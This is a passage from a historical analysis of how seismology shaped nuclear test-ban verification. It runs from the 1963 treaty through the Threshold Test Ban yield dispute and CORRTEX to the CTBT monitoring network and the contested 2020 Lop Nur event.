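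The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces) an extensive programme of underground testing. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

### Did bad seismology cost a treaty?

There is a good case that weak seismology prevented a full test ban. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody ever built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have made this monitoring about ten times more sensitive. Accurate advice might therefore have largely removed the need for inspections, which were the main Soviet objection.

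Eisenhower's change of mind is probably the best evidence for this reading. He had personally wanted a full test ban. In July 1959 his science adviser, relying on the faulty earthquake count, told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 seismic events a year equivalent to half a kiloton or more, and that without inspecting all of them there was almost no chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests", and over the following months he moved towards a limited treaty. The earthquake count contributed to this change but was not the only reason for it, since the adviser had also told him about muffling.

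The case for the politics-first view rests on the people who opposed a ban whatever the data showed. In August 1958, before anyone had seen the new Nevada results, officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission argued for continued testing. In April 1963, after estimates of the monitoring problem had improved, the Joint Chiefs wrote that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Perfect seismometers would not have answered that objection. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide for diplomats, observes more generally that governments can use verification to hide a lack of political will.

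As seismic estimates improved, the United States asked for fewer inspections but would not give them up. In July 1962 the Defense Department released research suggesting that detection was easier than earlier studies had indicated. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that the American negotiator Arthur Dean reportedly told journalists in Geneva that stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. Washington sent him the official position the same day. Soviet diplomats cited the research as proof that inspections were unnecessary.

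Some of the American caution was justified at the time. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton device about 350 metres down in a salt deposit in New Mexico. Seismologists using the standard methods estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, where only an earthquake could have occurred. Nobody could have inspected the site under the rules that the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960.

The mistake probably did the most damage in 1959 and 1960, when Eisenhower wanted a treaty and the two sides were close to agreeing on a threshold. It mattered less by 1963. American officials had corrected much of the earthquake count, but the Joint Chiefs still opposed a full ban, and Kennedy could not have been sure of a two-thirds vote in the Senate even if Khrushchev had agreed to more inspections.

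Archives could make this judgement firmer. The Air Force's working papers from 1958 to 1962 might show when its scientists began to doubt the earthquake count and whether they told anyone outside. If they kept quiet because the high figure suited the Air Force, it was not an honest mistake. Private letters and vote counts from 1963 might show whether sceptical senators would have supported a ban with reliable monitoring. Soviet leadership records are just as important, because five inspections would have been enough only if Khrushchev could have accepted them. He told Western visitors that offering three had used up his political credit with his colleagues.

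### What seismology gained

The dispute transformed seismology. In March 1959 a panel of American scientists recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving the field, which had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government provided the money, which paid for a network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, that recorded earthquakes and nuclear tests on the same kind of instrument. Before then, most records were on paper and rarely left the institution that made them. The new network gave geologists important evidence for the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, and by the late 1960s seismologists could use its data to routinely distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to about magnitude 4.5.

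## How a calibration error became a charge of cheating

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists had to estimate the yield of each test, which is harder than telling a test from an earthquake. American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet tests for years because they did not fully allow for how well the rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves. In the 1980s the US government relied on these estimates when it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty.

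### How the limit became 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev could not finish an agreement on long-range missiles in time for their July 1974 summit in Moscow, so they wanted another treaty to sign. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated it, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the work took five weeks and that the delegates left the most important number, the yield limit, to their leaders. His Soviet counterpart, Timerbaev, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that officials printed the text on special treaty paper with a blank space for that number.

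Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit. Van der Vink and Paine report that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits.

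The negotiators knew yield estimates would be uncertain. Carl Romney, whose earthquake estimates had been so wrong in 1959, led the American work on seismic detection. Each side promised to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, along with data on the rock, for calibration. They also agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations.

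But they would exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty. President Carter set it aside because he wanted a complete ban, and some senators later hesitated to approve it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Ratifying the treaty would have given them the data to reduce that doubt.

### Why hot rock under Nevada mattered

The main American test site is in a geologically active part of Nevada, where the rock far below the surface is unusually hot. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of the P-waves that analysts used to estimate yield. The rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan is older and colder, so an explosion there produces stronger signals at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. American analysts had derived their yield formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is also hot.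 Before applying it to a Soviet test, they had to subtract a bias correction from the magnitude.

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published formula for each site, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which is about 467 kilotons. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada would have a magnitude of 5.68, so the analyst needs to subtract 0.40 from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

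| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Yield from the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 467 kt |
| Half (0.20) | 5.88 | 265 kt |
| Full (0.40) | 5.68 | 150 kt |

This is only an illustration, because the US government kept the constants in its own formula secret, but the gap is realistic. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives average magnitudes for a 150-kiloton test of 5.74 in Nevada and 6.12 at Semipalatinsk, a difference of 0.38.

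American officials had evidence of the problem from one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the deep rock is cooler than under Nevada. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The 1977 decision to apply half the correction

Both countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, and the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests soon reported Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended about half the correction that the data supported. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the adopted correction at 0.2, when the evidence supported at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

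The panel had a defensible reason for this. It wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, and an intelligence agency may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed violation. But a correction chosen for that purpose will tend to produce yields that are too high, and these are poor evidence that a particular test broke the limit. The case is a good example of the concern about hidden assumptions. The panel's judgement about which mistake would be worse became part of a number that looked like a property of the rock, and the secrecy of the formula made this hard for outsiders to notice.

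Conservatives objected to the correction for the opposite reason. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, describes the correction as the Carter administration's way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. Geology alone can explain the correction. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, so analysts could use them to check the P-wave estimates. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P-waves gave yields three to four times those from surface waves. The two methods still disagreed with a correction of 0.2, but they agreed with one of about 0.35 for the Soviet Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, and about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

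### The case that the Soviet Union was cheating

The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed "likely" violations of the limit. It based this partly on several Soviet tests that had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but the difference in rock would produce such a gap even if the yields were equal.

A better argument, which the Heritage Foundation set out in detail, compared Soviet tests in the same area with one another instead of comparing the two countries' test sites. Seismic waves from such tests pass through the same rock, so the comparison holds even if the correction is wrong. The largest explosions at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, roughly doubled in yield after 1978. If the earlier ones had been near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones must have been near 300 kilotons. But if the later ones were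 legal, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at no more than half the limit. The Heritage Foundation found such restraint hard to believe of a government that, in its view, stretched every arms agreement it signed.

The administration also worried about what the Soviet military could gain from violations that nobody could prove. Defense Department witnesses told the Senate in 1987 that most warheads on Soviet long-range land-based missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons. A secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons would therefore be useful to Soviet designers, while American designers were keeping to the limit. The witnesses said the treaty could not stop the Soviet Union from carrying out such tests "at least occasionally".

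Supporters of this case also did not think that the promised exchange of data would solve the problem. A government that had been cheating could report falsely low yields for its calibration tests, which would make all its other tests look smaller too. The United States therefore wanted to measure Soviet explosions itself, at the test site. The request was reasonable, whatever the motives of the people making it.

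Some of those motives had little to do with measurement. The Heritage Foundation opposed ratification even with good verification, because it thought the United States needed to test larger weapons.

### What the critics answered

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the charges and gave two other possible explanations for the doubling at Shagan River. Yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The report also noted that the Soviet government had invited American scientists to calibrate the site in 1987. Better calibration would improve estimates of past as well as future tests, so the invitation would have been a strange risk for a government that had cheated.

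Estimates with a fuller correction were close to the limit. The study includes calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. P-waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where available lowered the average to 150. In 1987, Sykes had told a general audience in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that American estimates of Soviet yields were usually too high.

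Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought small errors in the formula or unusual rock could explain this, but accepted that the tests might have been somewhat over the limit. The two sets of calculations are consistent with modest breaches but give little support to claims of tests at 300 kilotons.

Ordinary measurement error was bound to make some legal tests look illegal. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will register above it. The study's *Executive Summary* reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above it.

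The critics could also answer part of the argument about military gain, because Soviet designers may not have needed illegal tests for the missiles they deployed in the late 1970s. The limit took effect almost two years after the signing, and both countries used the time to test large weapons. Ifft cites reports of at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. The director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified in 1987 that the United States had obtained the data it needed for its new strategic warheads just before the limit began, and normally assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. This reasoning does not cover later designs.

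*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes beyond the evidence when it claims that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". Officials had good reason to know that their estimates were too high, but this is different from knowing that every Soviet test was legal. Ifft wrote after the Cold War that he still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

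### What "a factor of two" meant

The Defense Department's witnesses relied heavily on the old factor-of-two estimate of seismic accuracy. They told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a yield as high as 300. Listeners could easily have thought that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit with almost no chance of discovery.

Even with that uncertainty, more than half of all measurements of a 150-kiloton test will fall between 118 and 190 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test has about a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of registering as 600 or more, which a cheating country would find very hard to explain.

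The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the odds of hiding two such tests were 1 in 1,600, and the odds of hiding three were 1 in 64,000. These figures understate the risk because the calculation treats the error in each measurement as independent. According to the study itself, most of the uncertainty came from the lack of calibration, which skews the estimates for every test at a site in the same direction. A country could exploit this error if it knew the other side was consistently underestimating its tests. But the Americans were probably overestimating Soviet tests, because they had applied only half the needed correction.

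Small violations would have been easier to hide. If the factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates were purely random, a single 200-kiloton test would register as 150 kilotons or less about one time in five. The administration had reason to worry about violations of that size, but its witnesses talked about tests of 300 kilotons or more.

Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is F = exp(ln K ÷ √Z). The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel when analysts average them. For methods that are each accurate to a factor of two:

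| Independent methods | Combined factor | 95% range around an estimate of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 75 to 300 kt |
| 2 | 1.6 | 92 to 245 kt |
| 3 | 1.5 | 101 to 224 kt |

For three methods, for example, ln 2 is 0.693, and dividing by √3 gives 0.400. The exponential of 0.400 is 1.49.

Averaging cannot remove an error that affects every test at a site in the same way, so analysts still needed to calibrate. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combined methods could measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 without calibration, and 1.3 with it. The administration continued to tell Congress that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

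### The rival method

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX, which works as follows.

1. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device, and lower an electrical cable into it.
2. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and makes it shorter.
3. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which gives the remaining length from moment to moment.
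4. Analysts calculate how fast the shock wave is spreading. In the same rock, a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so they can estimate the yield.

The administration called CORRTEX a direct measurement and claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But its estimates also depend on the properties of the rock and on knowing exactly how far the cable is from the device. Van der Vink and Paine report that an error of one metre in that distance can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the estimates ranged from about 45 to 175 kilotons over 4.5 milliseconds. Analysts got close to the actual yield by choosing a narrower interval, which they could do because they had experience with that kind of rock.

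The method was also intrusive. Foreign staff might spend ten weeks at a test site before each explosion, and their cables could pick up an electromagnetic pulse that would reveal details of the weapon's design. The method could not detect secret tests, because it required the testing country to cooperate by having a hole dug for the inspectors' cable beside the explosion.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. It recommended CORRTEX as one way to calibrate a site, after which seismologists could do without it. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the office's study was "flawed", but supplied no technical evidence when asked. Van der Vink had directed the study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it. However, the study's advisory panel included scientists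 from three American weapons laboratories and a former director of the CIA, though the panel did not formally endorse the conclusions.

Officials had accepted an uncertainty in 1974 that was a factor of about 2.5 by the statistical convention of the 1980s. They now wanted a factor of 1.3, and according to the study, many people thought they had picked that figure because CORRTEX could meet it. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues" because time spent on the method would delay a complete test ban. Gaffney opposed such a ban, so he had little reason to invent this.

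### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1986 Reagan proposed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that they first fix the verification of the 1974 treaty, after which the United States would negotiate further limits on testing. Gorbachev agreed, although he had been pressing for a complete ban. A Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow did not want to offend Washington while seeking agreements on larger weapons issues.

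Each country then let the other measure one of its explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that Soviet seismologists, measuring from a distance, had got 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test was legal.

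This does not show that seismology was more accurate. There was only one test to compare, the Soviet figure came from a state news agency, and 163 is 16 per cent above 140, well within the margin of error that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. But American officials now had to explain why one of their own legal tests had measured above the limit, and their explanation applied equally well to Soviet tests.

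### Ratification and what corrected the error

The two governments had finally exchanged their calibration data in June 1988. The following year a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with Norwegian seismic recordings and found that all agreed to within a factor of 1.3. Ringdal (1989) also concluded that the Norwegian recordings could give very accurate yields. But the fit would have been just as good if the Soviet Union had understated all its published yields by the same proportion, so the explosion that Americans had measured at Semipalatinsk with their own cable was a valuable check. The US government refused to publish that explosion's yield, although Soviet officials had apparently agreed to its release.

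In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing the violations as "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The new verification rules let each side use CORRTEX on the other's tests above 50 kilotons, inspect sites for tests above 35 kilotons, and record some tests at seismic stations in the other's country. The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

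The data exchange came too late to explain most of the correction. Scientists working within the Defense Department had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s and published their results. The government adopted half the correction in 1977 and raised it several times over the next decade. British seismologists, whose methods gave lower Soviet yields, won their long argument with the Americans. By August 1987, before the exchange or the joint experiment, Evernden and Marsh thought the government was moving towards the right value. The National Research Council says the joint experiment validated the seismologists' results, so they must have had those results before the experiment.

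Politics probably explains why the charge lasted longer than the science behind it. In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency was still telling Congress that violations were likely, on the grounds that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. A model-builder could fairly reply that some senators had doubted the measurements in 1987, and that none voted against the treaty once they had better ones. But the Cold War was ending by the time they voted, and the Bush administration made clear that it would not consider further limits until the new rules had been in use for an unspecified time. Soviet inspectors later monitored two American tests under those rules, but American inspectors monitored no Soviet tests because the last one had taken place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

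## Does monitoring built together create trust that lasts?

While American and Soviet officials argued over the yields of each other's nuclear tests, scientists from both countries worked on a committee in Geneva to design a monitoring system for all governments to share. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of their design. If the joint-construction view is right, rivals who built the system together should still trust it when their relations worsen.

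### Twenty years of rehearsal

The Conference on Disarmament's predecessor set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the Group had to specify a world network of seismic stations, a fast way to send their data, and centres to process it. The Group held five sessions and recommended a global system in March 1978, according to Husebye and Ringdal (1978). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests, but those talks lapsed in 1980 and governments did not negotiate one again until 1994.

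The Group kept meeting once or twice a year anyway. More than 50 countries took part over two decades, and the Group worked by consensus, so any of them could block a report. Consensus made the work slow, but it meant that Washington and Moscow had both accepted every procedure the Group finished.

The Group also tested its procedures. In 1984, the year after the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks with the United States, 37 countries sent in seismic data over weather services' circuits. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* describes how centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the data and sent lists of located events back to the participants. The countries mostly exchanged measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, so analysts had to trust whoever had read them from the recordings. In August 1986 the Soviet Union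 proposed exchanging the recordings themselves, and the Group tried this on a large scale in 1991.

By the time the Group planned a third test, a treaty looked likely. *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996) explains that the Group decided on this test in 1993 partly to give the treaty's negotiators timely technical information. The test was the trial network that ran at full scale from January 1995. Its data centre near Washington published a bulletin of each day's events, about 50 in all, three to five days later.

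The clearest effect on the treaty was in its seismic network, which has about as many primary stations as the trial had. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies and gave the Group much of the credit. Negotiators in 1958 had badly needed a trial network like the Group's.

The Group had much less influence on whether there would be a treaty. Its first design was ready 16 years before the negotiations began, which happened only after the Cold War had ended and the US Congress had imposed a testing moratorium in 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Clinton at first considered a temporary ban that would permit very small explosions, then decided in 1995 on a permanent one with no permitted yield. The treaty would therefore forbid explosions too small for any network to identify.

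### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side would place seismic stations near the other's main nuclear test site. By July, American scientists had instruments running near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The US government had no part in the deal and restricted visits by the Soviet scientists who were supposed to work near the Nevada test site.

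The stations were close enough to record regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and upper mantle. The National Academy of Sciences reports that most American monitoring of foreign tests before 1987 relied on waves that passed through the deep interior. Those waves are useful for monitoring a large country that denies access, but for explosions below one kiloton they can be too weak for a single distant station to detect. Regional waves are stronger, though harder to interpret because they depend on the local rock. The recordings from Kazakhstan showed that the hard rock there had little background vibration and carried regional waves well.

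The arrangement weakened the argument in Washington that the Soviet Union would never allow useful monitoring on its own soil, and it showed Moscow that foreign seismometers could operate near a secret site without disaster. But the Soviet Union was observing a testing moratorium when the stations opened, and after it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off the instruments during its explosions. The private scientists could therefore study the rock around the site but not the tests themselves. The two governments went further with their joint experiment of 1988.

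The Soviet offer to exchange full recordings reached Geneva only weeks after the first American instruments started up. The stations may not have prompted the offer, because Gorbachev was pressing for a test ban that year and had reason both to allow the stations and to offer the recordings.

### What the treaty's network does

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when it is complete: 321 stations and 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples. As of February 2026, 307 of them were certified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna.

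| Technology | Stations | Where it contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Underground and underwater tests |
| Radionuclide (radioactive particles and gases) | 80 | Underground, underwater and atmospheric tests |
| Infrasound | 60 | Atmospheric tests |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | Underwater tests |

Primary seismic stations send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send it on request from the data centre. Many primary stations are arrays of seismometers spread over several square kilometres. Analysts add the signals together, which strengthens a real wave and partly cancels the noise. In theory the gain is the square root of the number of sensors, though the real gain is somewhat smaller. At the theoretical gain, 16 sensors can detect a wave a quarter the size of the smallest one a single sensor can detect, an improvement of 0.6 in magnitude.

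Every member state can get the recordings as well as the centre's bulletins, which matters most to countries without monitoring systems of their own. In 1963 governments were content to let the nuclear powers watch each other, but by the 1990s, the National Academy of Sciences reports, they wanted a truly international system. The United States gained too, because host countries accepted international stations in places where they would never have allowed a US Air Force station.

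The centre leaves the verdict to governments, as they understandably wanted. A state with good intelligence would not want an international official to clear a suspect, and a weaker state might fear that a great power would pressure that official into accusing it. Governments may also use evidence from their own satellites and sensors.

If a government suspects a test, the treaty allows it to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them, while China had wanted each one to need two-thirds approval. The 30-vote rule was a compromise. Negotiators had also disagreed in 1958 about who should decide on inspections, and nearly 40 years of advances in seismology had not settled the question.

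Shared seismic recordings have cleared a country of a suspected nuclear test at least once. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya was a Russian nuclear test. Seismologists outside government obtained the data and located the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. It was an earthquake, and the US government dropped its suspicion within months.

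### North Korea's six tests

The CTBTO (2026) confirms that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The magnitudes in the table below are rounded. The yields are calculated with the Semipalatinsk and Nevada formulas from the dispute over Soviet testing, because nobody outside North Korea has calibrated its test site.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield if the rock is like Semipalatinsk | Yield if the rock is like Nevada |
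|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | 1.7 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | 5 kt |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | 16 kt |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kt | 12 kt |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | 29 kt |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | 490 kt |

Most published estimates fall within or close to these ranges. The ranges are wide, but a ban on all tests applies whatever the yield, so the kind of error that damaged trust in the 1980s did little harm here.

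The test-ban treaty's monitoring network was far from complete in 2006, but it still detected North Korea's nuclear test of about a kiloton. A station in Canada later detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test. This evidence mattered because seismic waves can show that an explosion happened but not that it was nuclear. The network detected no such xenon after North Korea's 2009 test, so a government relying on its data alone would have had a weaker case that the explosion was nuclear.

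China and Russia joined the other members of the Security Council in condemning the tests and imposing sanctions, and no government seriously disputed that the explosions had happened. However, North Korea announced every test itself. The tests show that the network can detect explosions of this size, but they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disputed signal from a country that denied testing.

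### The Senate vote and the scientific reviews

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, which left supporters 19 votes short of the two-thirds they needed. Verification was one of the main objections. Shortly before the vote, the press revealed that the CIA doubted it could monitor very small Russian tests precisely.

Many senators were at least as worried about American weapons. Instead of testing its warheads, the government planned to maintain them through computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of ageing parts. According to the Congressional Research Service, Henry Kissinger and two other former senior officials argued that this programme was too new to judge. Six former defence secretaries warned that experienced designers would retire and leave "an extended unlearning curve". Senator Olympia Snowe said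 it might take years or decades to learn whether the methods were reliable, and Senator John Warner wanted safety "beyond any reasonable doubt".

The Clinton administration answered with $45 billion over ten years for the programme and a promise that the president would consider leaving the treaty if an essential weapon could no longer be certified. Caspar Weinberger, one of the six former defence secretaries, doubted that a president would ever leave. This dispute was not about seismic monitoring. Party politics also played a part, since the leadership held the vote even though 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone it. Perfect monitoring would probably have won a few votes, but it is hard to find 19 senators whose only objection was to the monitoring.

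In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences judged that the ability to monitor unconcealed nuclear tests was "significantly better than has commonly been believed". It thought the network could detect and identify explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. A second review in 2012 found that both monitoring and the upkeep of warheads had improved further.

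Neither review led to another vote. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but he never had a plausible way to get 67 votes, and he put much of his effort into a missile treaty with Russia that passed with only 71. The Senate therefore never provided a clear test of the model-builders' prediction that objections fade as instruments improve, but the available evidence counts against it. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service still reported that some opponents saw many opportunities for evasion and others wanted new weapons that would need testing.

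### Russia's withdrawal

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, arguing that Russia should be in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running.

Technical cooperation has continued despite the political break. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries held an exercise in Namibia, where one team played inspectors and others played the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told Kommersant that Russian experts were of course taking part (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). This is what the joint-construction view predicts, and it happened when relations between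 Russia and the West were very bad. But this shared work did not stop Moscow from revoking its ratification of the test-ban treaty. The experts were also practicing for inspections that cannot yet take place, because the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, according to Newsday. But when a senator from Nevada asked him to rule out an explosive test, Wright replied that the decision "comes down to the commander in chief", according to an article posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

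The following February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large cavity to muffle the seismic waves. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

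The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Vienna cited this reply to refute the charge. The reply could not refute it, because the network reliably identifies only explosions of about 500 tons or more, and the Americans were alleging a smaller or muffled one.

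Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event's magnitude as 2.75 and its time as 9:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Connecticut Public, 2026). The recording came from a station of the shared network in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. The CTBTO then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone. The coordinates it published are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. However, locations based on such weak signals are rough.

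The size of the signal doesn't rule out the American claim. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary underground explosion of about 5 tons. Liang cites the 2012 review's estimate that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, which would make the real yield roughly 110 to 220 tons. A test of that size could help China improve its weapon designs. This calculation assumes that the tremor was an explosion, and it is rough because the formula comes from much larger tests.

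NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined recordings from the same moment and found P-waves that were strong compared with the S-waves. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one station has a good recording. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* could not settle it either.

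In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) searched three days of the shared recordings for events that routine processing had missed, comparing them with the waveforms of 76 past events in the region. The official bulletin lists only one event there for those days, a tremor of magnitude 3.87 that was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's search found 30 events. Most were in known active spots, and 20 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. The disputed tremor also falls in those hours. Yeaw argued that its signal came from a single blast, unlike typical mining explosions, but the search shows how much ordinary activity occurs below about magnitude 4, the level down to which the bulletin is complete in this region.

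Because the data were shared, the dispute was much narrower than the one over Soviet yields. Outsiders could check the time and strength of the signal within days, and neither government claimed that the other had forged it. The data effectively ruled out a large, unconcealed Chinese test that day. Both governments also cited the network, which suggests they think other countries trust it. Yet neither changed its position. On 23 February Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion", and by September the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories was writing that the United States had "determined" that China conducted a test (NNSA, 2026). That month the agency also set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of muffled blasts.

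Robert Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and inspections, which its drafters intended for cases like this one. Governments could use some of these voluntarily before the treaty is in force. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, proposed that the nuclear powers hold consultations and take confidence-building steps at their former test sites.

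More stations would also help. Yeaw said China had refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its site in Nevada. If so, China has declined an arrangement that the Soviet Academy of Sciences accepted in 1986.

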